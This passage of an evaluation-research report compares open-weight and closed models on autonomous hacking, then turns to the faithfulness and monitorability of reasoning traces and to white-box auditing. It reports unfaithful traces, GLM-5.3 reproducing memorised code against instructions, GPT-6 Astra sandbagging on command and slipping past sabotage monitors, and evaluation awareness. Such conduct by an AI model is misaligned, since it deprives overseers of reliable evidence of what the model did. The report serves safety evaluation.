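These calculations leave out the uncertainty in Epoch's scores. Kimi K2.6 trails Gemini 3 Pro by less than 2 points, which could be noise, since Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch tests this by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

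This rule can shorten the lag considerably. If Kimi K2.6 counted as level with every leading model released before 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out, its lag on release would fall from five months to about two and a half. The published intervals are not enough to check whether it did count as level, because Epoch compares models within each recalculation.

#### Why four months and 8 points do not match

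Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score rises by fewer than 5 points in four months, and a gap of 8 points corresponds to almost seven months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when open-weight models have caught up. The four-month figure counts them as caught up if they come out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations, whereas the 8-point figure is the difference between two best estimates. Epoch says the lag would be six months if it required the open-weight model to have the strictly higher score. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, the lower end of Epoch's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The small remaining difference is unsurprising because the index moves in jumps as developers release models.

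Six months therefore better summarizes how far open-weight models lagged in early 2026, and four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow. The cybersecurity lag of six to seven months looks much longer than the four-month estimate of the general lag, but hardly longer than the stricter six-month estimate.

The October 2025 figures have the same mismatch. At 14 points a year, a three-month lag would be 3.5 points, half the 7-point gap Epoch AI reported. Choosing a different rule changes the lag by more than the increase from three months to four, so that increase is weak evidence that open-weight developers were falling further behind.

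### CAISI's item response scale

CAISI also combines results from different tests, using an approach inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who answered different questions. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model that solves hard tasks therefore gets a higher ability score than one that solves the same number of easy tasks.

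CAISI's scale works in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An increase of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In the standard form of such a model, the relation is:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its odds of success are 1 to 1, so it succeeds half the time. A model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task and succeeds about 91% of the time. On a task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 53% of the time. On a task that the weaker model solves 91% of the time, the stronger one would reach 99%.

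The same difference in ability can add 43 percentage points on one task and 8 on another. Raw percentages would therefore make progress seem to slow as models approached the top of a test, as happened with MMLU-Pro. The item response scale corrects for this if some tasks are still hard enough to separate the models. But it reduces everything a model can do to one number, which may not describe a model with unusual strengths and weaknesses well.

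### AISI's study of July 2026

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the open-weight model most capable at hacking when it came out.

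The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, web security and finding software vulnerabilities. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each.

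At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. These pairings stayed the same when AISI checked them with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

The second part tested whether a model could sustain a long attack on its own. AISI used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

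AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months combines GLM-5.2's results from both parts. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests. The 4-to-7-month figure applies only to the best open-weight model. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was already behind the best closed models at that time.

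The study also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertised:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on the network | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One run of 100 million tokens on the network | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
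| One short task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time, so they compare what the two models cost for the same result. The costs per run on the network are not comparable in this way, because V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have been different.

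A tester could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The lag may therefore be longer when measured at equal numbers of tokens than at equal cost, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help.

AISI lists several limits to its results. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It considers its evidence from simulated networks weaker because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

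The study's timing also matters because GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, which is what defenders who hope to use the lag to prepare most need to know. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's data already showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing the 32 steps.

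### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 soon after Moonshot launched it. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and updated it on 12 August. For the comparison, they turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have made those models look less capable than they were. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

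The institutes used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working exploit. The benchmark records how far the model gets through a series of stages, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

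Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Its score came entirely from stages before code execution, which it did not achieve on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved code execution on an average of 20 tasks. The code execution result is a better measure of whether Kimi K3 could build a finished exploit than the overall score.

Another official report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which is roughly equal to one task out of 41. Ordinary variation between runs or a change in the testing setup could account for it. The difference is too small to affect the ranking.

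On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done this, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its one success in ten attempts on the test network is statistically compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. How far Kimi K3 lags on this network therefore depends on whether the threshold is completing the attack once or doing so reliably.

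The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months. It places Kimi K3 on CAISI's item response scale, but with a wider margin of error than other models, because the estimate uses only the ExploitBench results. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

Irregular, a security research company, found a similar pattern when it ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports good results on short technical tasks and the first confirmed success by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. On FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to cybersecurity knowledge than to the ability to keep a long operation going after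 setbacks. This fits the results on The Last Ones, although Irregular compared the models on different tasks.

### Later tests of GLM-5.3

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The Straits Times reports that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind leading US models (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

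Barry estimated that the same model lagged by six to seven months. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August, the strongest closed models were those released around early February, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Four months before the launch, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview. So the four-month estimate suggests that an open-weight model had come close to repeating the jump of April 2026, but Barry's does not.

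Anthropic's own tests support the shorter lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. However, this is one benchmark covering one piece of software, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors' models. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also used the comparison to argue that Z.ai had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Barry's index combines many more tests, and a model that does unusually well on one may still be average on the rest.

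Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The closed models' safeguards may have affected these comparisons. Unlike AISI and CAISI, Z.ai could not turn off its competitors' filters, so any tests it ran on their public versions would have included refusals.

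Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of tests were not identical. The choice of scenarios probably does not explain the whole difference, but the difference cannot be converted into a lag.

### Why the estimates disagree

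Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or accidentally include the test's answers in the training data (known as contamination). Both raise the score without a matching improvement in ability. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, an index based mostly on public tests understates the lag.

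In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the rules. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted these as successes. Closed models can memorise answers too, so memorisation makes the lag look smaller only if it raises open-weight scores more than closed ones.

Unusual tests offer some protection, because developers are less likely to have prepared for them. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports results on WeirdML, a set of 19 strange machine-learning tasks that require a model to study the data carefully. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had matched its WeirdML score, though DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update had come closer. Epoch's average lag for a period that included those months was three months. The WeirdML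 analysis involves few models and describes its conclusions as tentative, but the difference is large, and the seven-month lag in furniture assembly is also longer than Epoch's average.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. Cloutier and colleagues call it a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all models, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, so it showed no gap. Closed models began to solve its tasks in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so that summer. The gap that appeared in the meantime reflected the difficulty of the tasks as much as any change in the models' relative abilities. Old tests can be too easy to show a gap. Nearly every model does well on MMLU-Pro, for example.

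Weak elicitation can distort the estimates in the other direction. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability, for instance with better prompts, better tools or more computation. The developer of a closed model usually knows how to get the best from it, while a government tester may run an open-weight model with a generic setup. AISI thinks this made its open-weight results slightly too low.

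More computation alone can greatly improve a model's measured performance. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional experts. Lyptus measured each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

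Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so this increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than the 5.7-month lag it found for open models. A tester who gave the closed model the larger budget and the open-weight model the smaller one could nearly triple the apparent lag. Equal budgets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because some models benefit more from extra tokens than others.

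The lag is also hard to measure because closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, so it may leave such models out. If a company has a model months before the public can use it, a lag calculated from release dates understates the gap between what closed and open-weight developers can build. Release dates are still the right choice for comparing the models that people can use.

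Much of the recent official testing covers only hacking, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Kimi K2 Thinking came closer to GPT-5 in mathematics than in hacking, so an estimate of its lag based on hacking would have been a poor guide to its mathematics. Such an estimate would be at least as unreliable for abilities such as planning laboratory work, which the hacking tests do not measure.

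## Visible and hidden reasoning

The hacking tests above mainly scored how far each model got. A reasoning trace can help a tester see how the model got there, such as whether it worked out an answer or copied it from a file it should not have opened. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read the whole trace, but most closed services give users only a summary or nothing.

### What users can see

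DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and similar models write their reasoning trace as ordinary text before the answer, so whoever runs the weights gets it automatically. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host gpt-oss can pass on the raw trace, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning trace from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives three considerations behind that decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. OpenAI hoped to read traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It argued that monitoring requires the model to write freely, so it would not train the trace to follow its policies or to please users. It also didn't want users to see an "unaligned" trace, so it showed them a summary written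 by a model.

This is a good argument for not training the trace, but a weaker one for hiding it. OpenAI could publish the raw text and still not train on reactions to it. Hiding the text mainly protects the company from competitors and from whatever an untrained trace might contain. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on the traces, which is the distillation problem again. He disliked the decision because he builds software on language models and needs to understand what they do.

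OpenAI still withholds the raw text of its models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, API customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't see. In explaining why the company shows only summaries, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety and doesn't mention competition.

Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it once did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. The company's current documentation, *Thinking*, says that no display setting returns the raw trace. Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary by default, while Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary. Several recent models may also refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer when asked.

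Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the reasoning model's chain of thought. If a summary leaves out something important, an outside tester can't tell which of the two models left it out.

### Visible, faithful and monitorable traces

A trace is *visible* to people who can read it. It is *faithful* if it contains what led to the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as misconduct.

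Suppose a model taking an exam finds the answer key in a file's metadata and answers C because of it. Without the key it would have answered B. The table gives four traces the model might write.

| Trace | Visible to the user | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing derivation of C that doesn't mention the key | Yes | No | No |
| "The metadata gives C, so I'll answer C", which only the developer can read | No | Yes | Yes, by the developer |
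| "The metadata gives C, which matches my calculation", although the calculation made no difference | Yes | No | Yes |
| "C, as given" | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | No |

A trace that includes an invented calculation is unfaithful, but a reader can still see from it that the model used the answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Baker and colleagues made this argument for monitoring imperfect traces. By contrast, a trace that reads "C, as given" is true but doesn't tell the reader where the answer came from.

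### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know everything that influenced a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding a known influence. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, they added one of six kinds of hint, such as somebody's opinion, a visual pattern or an answer in the metadata, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

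Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of its traces and R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted it were longer on average, so short reasoning alone doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for reward, under 2% of their traces mentioned it.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that he describes as open-weight. He used 498 questions in a total of 41,832 runs, and hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Seed-1.6-Flash may not be open-weight, because Young lists its parameter count as undisclosed, which would be unusual for a model that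 anyone could download.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies. Its rate was 74.8% in Young's, almost 36 points higher than in Anthropic's, while R1 and Claude were only 14 points apart in Anthropic's study. It is therefore hard to conclude from these numbers that open-weight models have more faithful traces than closed ones. Part of the difference may come from scoring. Young found that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The choice of questions and the wording of the hints could also matter.

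How often traces mention a hint also depends on the type of hint. In Young's tests, traces mentioned sycophancy hints, which suggest what the user believes, 53.9% of the time and consistency hints 35.5% of the time. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. R1's traces mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An average across such different hints is a poor guide to how well a monitor would catch any particular kind of misconduct.

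Reasoning models still seem to mention the cues that influence their answers more often than non-reasoning models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found a significant difference across several types of cue.

When the trace is hidden, testers miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that someone who asks a multiple-choice question wants a letter and a short justification, so the answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

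### Changing the trace and rerunning the model

Counting mentions shows what a trace contains, but not whether the text affected the answer. A tester who controls the trace can find out by resampling:

1. Record a trace and split it into sentences.
2. Choose a sentence, then delete it and everything after it.
3. Have the model continue from that point many times, keeping the continuations in which it writes something with a different meaning.
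4. Have it continue the same number of times with the original sentence in place.
5. Compare the final answers.

If the model answers correctly in 80 of 100 continuations with the sentence and 30 of 100 without it, the sentence had a large effect. If it answers correctly in 80 of 100 either way, the sentence made little difference, even if it seems important.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) applied this method to an open-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 100 continuations per comparison. It found that a few sentences had far more influence than the rest, usually those in which the model chose a plan or went back on an earlier step, and less often individual calculations. A safety reviewer with limited time might therefore start with the changes of plan.

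The method takes a lot of compute. Running 100 continuations from each sentence of a 100-sentence trace means generating 10,000 continuations, which is one reason to use a small model. The method also can't detect an influence that doesn't appear in the trace. If an unmentioned hint in the question pushes the model towards C, it does so in every continuation, so no sentence in the trace will stand out.

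Developers can run similar experiments on closed models. Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes into it. They found that answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the hidden reasoning of current Claude models, because Anthropic's API requires customers to send reasoning blocks back unchanged and ignores any text they add to an empty block.

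### Harmful content in the trace

Visible traces also create a problem for safety testing. A model can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, but the user of an open-weight model can still read the reasoning.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models harmful requests from two public test sets, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the trace and the final answer separately. Under their stricter measure, an output counted as unsafe if either gave substantial help with the request.

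Four small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family allowed a clean comparison because users can switch their reasoning on and off without changing the weights. The table shows the percentage of roughly 1,636 requests that produced unsafe text. The figures in the last column are approximate. Each is the rate without reasoning plus the increase that Latif and colleagues report for the stricter measure.

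| Parameters | Answer, reasoning off | Answer, reasoning on | Trace, reasoning on | Either, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 | 45.1 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 23.5 |

With reasoning on, about 4% to 5% of requests produced harmful text in the trace but not in the answer. A tester who scored only the answers would have missed between one in eleven and almost one in five of the unsafe outputs, depending on the model. For the largest model, the tester might also have concluded that reasoning made no difference to safety, because the increase in unsafe answers was not statistically significant. When harmful traces were also counted, the increase was about five percentage points and very unlikely to be due to chance.

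Models that fail to finish are a bigger problem for answer-only scoring. VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained heavily for reasoning, gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests. It gave unsafe answers to 140 of the 1,200 requests (11.7%), but 20.8% of its responses had unsafe text in the trace. Counting the missing answers as refusals would make the model look much safer than it was.

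Showing the judge the whole output doesn't solve this. In a separate test of VibeThinker-3B, with 200 requests and eight responses to each, Latif and colleagues found a lower unsafe rate when the judge read the complete response (15.4%) than when it read only the answer (16.6%). In 41 cases the judge called the answer unsafe but the complete response safe. These contradictions are a reason to score the reasoning and the answer separately, and not to trust small differences between automated scores. The judge also saw at most 6,000 characters of each text, so it could have missed harmful passages in the middle of a long trace.

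Latif and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were unsafe 2.5% to 5.5% of the time, but could not check the models' hidden traces. This matters less for misuse, because a user can't act on text that never leaves the developer's machines. An answer-only score is a reasonable measure of what a closed service gives its users, but it leaves out the traces that users of an open-weight model also get. Comparing the two scores therefore makes the open-weight model look safer than it is. The size of this effect in large open-weight models is unknown, since the study audited traces only from small ones.

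### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

A developer that hides traces from the public can still monitor them, as long as they remain informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its flagship model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In OpenAI's tests, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the task includes a planted hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the model took or judges whether the model cheated on a programming task. The monitor always sees the task, along with the model's trace, its actions, or both.

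OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears (the square of their geometric mean). A monitor that catches 80% of misconduct and clears 90% of innocent behaviour scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent behaviour.

Monitors that read Astra's traces did worse than those that read Sol's at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces. Some were empty or nearly so, and the short traces often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, but not on one set of health questions. There, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the traces contained what looked like an independent reason for them. The monitor could see these traces, but they were unfaithful, like the convincing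 derivation in the exam example.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though OpenAI attributes some of the improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors that saw both traces and actions, which OpenAI uses for the deployed model, generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own trace, such as writing only in lowercase. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its trace could in principle make it misleading. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI told it to, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

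Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows the model's ability to do so rather than its tendency. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol, which is why the company released it. But confidence in such tests depends partly on reading traces, so a good result is harder to verify when the traces are less informative. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model is safe, but it has not said what the limit is.

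The cause of the change in controllability is also uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's "looped Transformer" design, in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly. Such a design could let future models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the change, and fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces. The experts worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning.

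Several OpenAI staff, including Jakub Pachocki, had given a similar warning in a 2025 paper they co-authored, which described trace monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

### What outside evaluators receive

Some outsiders see more of a model's reasoning than ordinary customers do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could read GPT-5's reasoning traces when it evaluated the model in 2025. In older documentation, Anthropic told customers to contact its sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed the full traces of Claude 4 models. Such access depends on the developer's consent, and someone who gets it for one model may not get it for the next.

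Evaluators can also get settings that the public cannot use. UK AISI tested Astra without a reasoning trace, a setting that OpenAI has no current plans to offer. According to OpenAI, the results suggest that without a trace, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. When a model needs no written reasoning for a task, monitors can inspect only its actions.

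Other researchers can't repeat that test or OpenAI's trace tests on Astra without similar access. Anyone with enough hardware can run equivalent tests on an open-weight model and publish the traces so that others can check the scoring.

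## What auditors can do with the weights

A reasoning trace can leave out the real cause of an answer. Auditors who have the weights don't have to rely on the trace alone, because they can measure and alter the computation that produced it. But they can't tell from the weights how the developer trained the model or what safeguards are added when it is deployed.

### Levels of access

Software testers call a test black-box if they see only a program's inputs and outputs, and white-box if they can inspect its workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a developer built and deployed a system.

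| Access | What a tester gets | What a tester can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the tester chooses | How the system, including its filters, responds to those inputs | Whether a refusal came from the model or a filter; failures nobody thought to test for |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Most of the model's internal workings |
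| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | What information the model holds internally, and which parts of it affect the output | What the training data contained; how the developer's own service filters requests |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where a problem came from, and how the developer dealt with it | How the model behaves, unless the tester can also run it |

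Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. A program can use them to find inputs that make the model fail, while a black-box tester has to find such inputs by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any test on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

Black-box tests can reveal behavior that does not come from a model's weights. A researcher who studies R1's weights, for example, learns nothing about the keyword filter on DeepSeek's service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice.

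In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading closed models had little more than black-box access. A year later, the release of R1 gave everyone white-box access to a reasoning model close to the best available. Casper and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on open-weight risks, credit the release with enabling independent safety research. Closed developers have since given selected outsiders more access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the raw reasoning traces.

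### How a probe reads a model's activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property from this list. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
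2. They ran the model on every prompt and recorded one layer's activations at the last token.
3. They subtracted the "evaluator" activations from the "real user" activations in each pair, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction.
4. To score a new prompt, they multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and added up the results. A high score meant that the prompt looked like ordinary use to the probe, and a low score that it looked like a test.

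Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for real users and (1, 1) for evaluators. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The real-user average scores 6.4 and the evaluator average 1.4. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is closer to the evaluator average, so it looks like a test.

Heidari and colleagues tested whether probes could tell real conversations from test questions in six open-weight models, including the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think. They used 100 real conversations and 100 questions from MASK, an honesty test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random conversation and a random test question in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. However, some layers of the Olmo models did worse than guessing,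 so an auditor who picked the wrong layer could miss the signal.

### How steering changes behaviour

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing. In the example above, subtracting 2.5 times the direction would move the real-user average from (4, 5) to (2.5, 3) and lower its score from 6.4 to 3.9. They then check whether the model behaves more as it does in a test.

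Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "evaluator" on 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 graded how clearly each output showed awareness of being tested, from 0 for no sign to 3 for a deliberate change of strategy. Steering raised the average grade by up to about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, but by only about 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Steering too strongly can break a model. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings, and the researchers left these out of their averages. A tester who counted empty responses as good behaviour would reach the wrong conclusion.

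### How sparse autoencoders split activations into features

Probes and steering both require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that can suggest candidates. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes how it works:

1. An encoder turns a list of activations into a list of *features*, most of them zero.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are active.
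3. Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each active feature:

error = (distance between original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty λ forces the network to represent each state with few features, so a feature is more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

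*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to whole steps of a model's reasoning. A small classifier using the resulting features predicted whether a step was correct at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. An auditor could use such features to flag doubtful steps, but an improvement of that size wouldn't be enough to certify a trace as sound.

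The names people give to directions can also be misleading. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used nine sparse autoencoders to build steering vectors for five traits of an agent. The strongest, for autonomy, had an effect of 1.04 standard deviations. But all five vectors mainly changed the model's general readiness to act without asking. An auditor would have had no reason to doubt the autonomy vector's name without testing the others as well.

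### Evaluation awareness as a worked case

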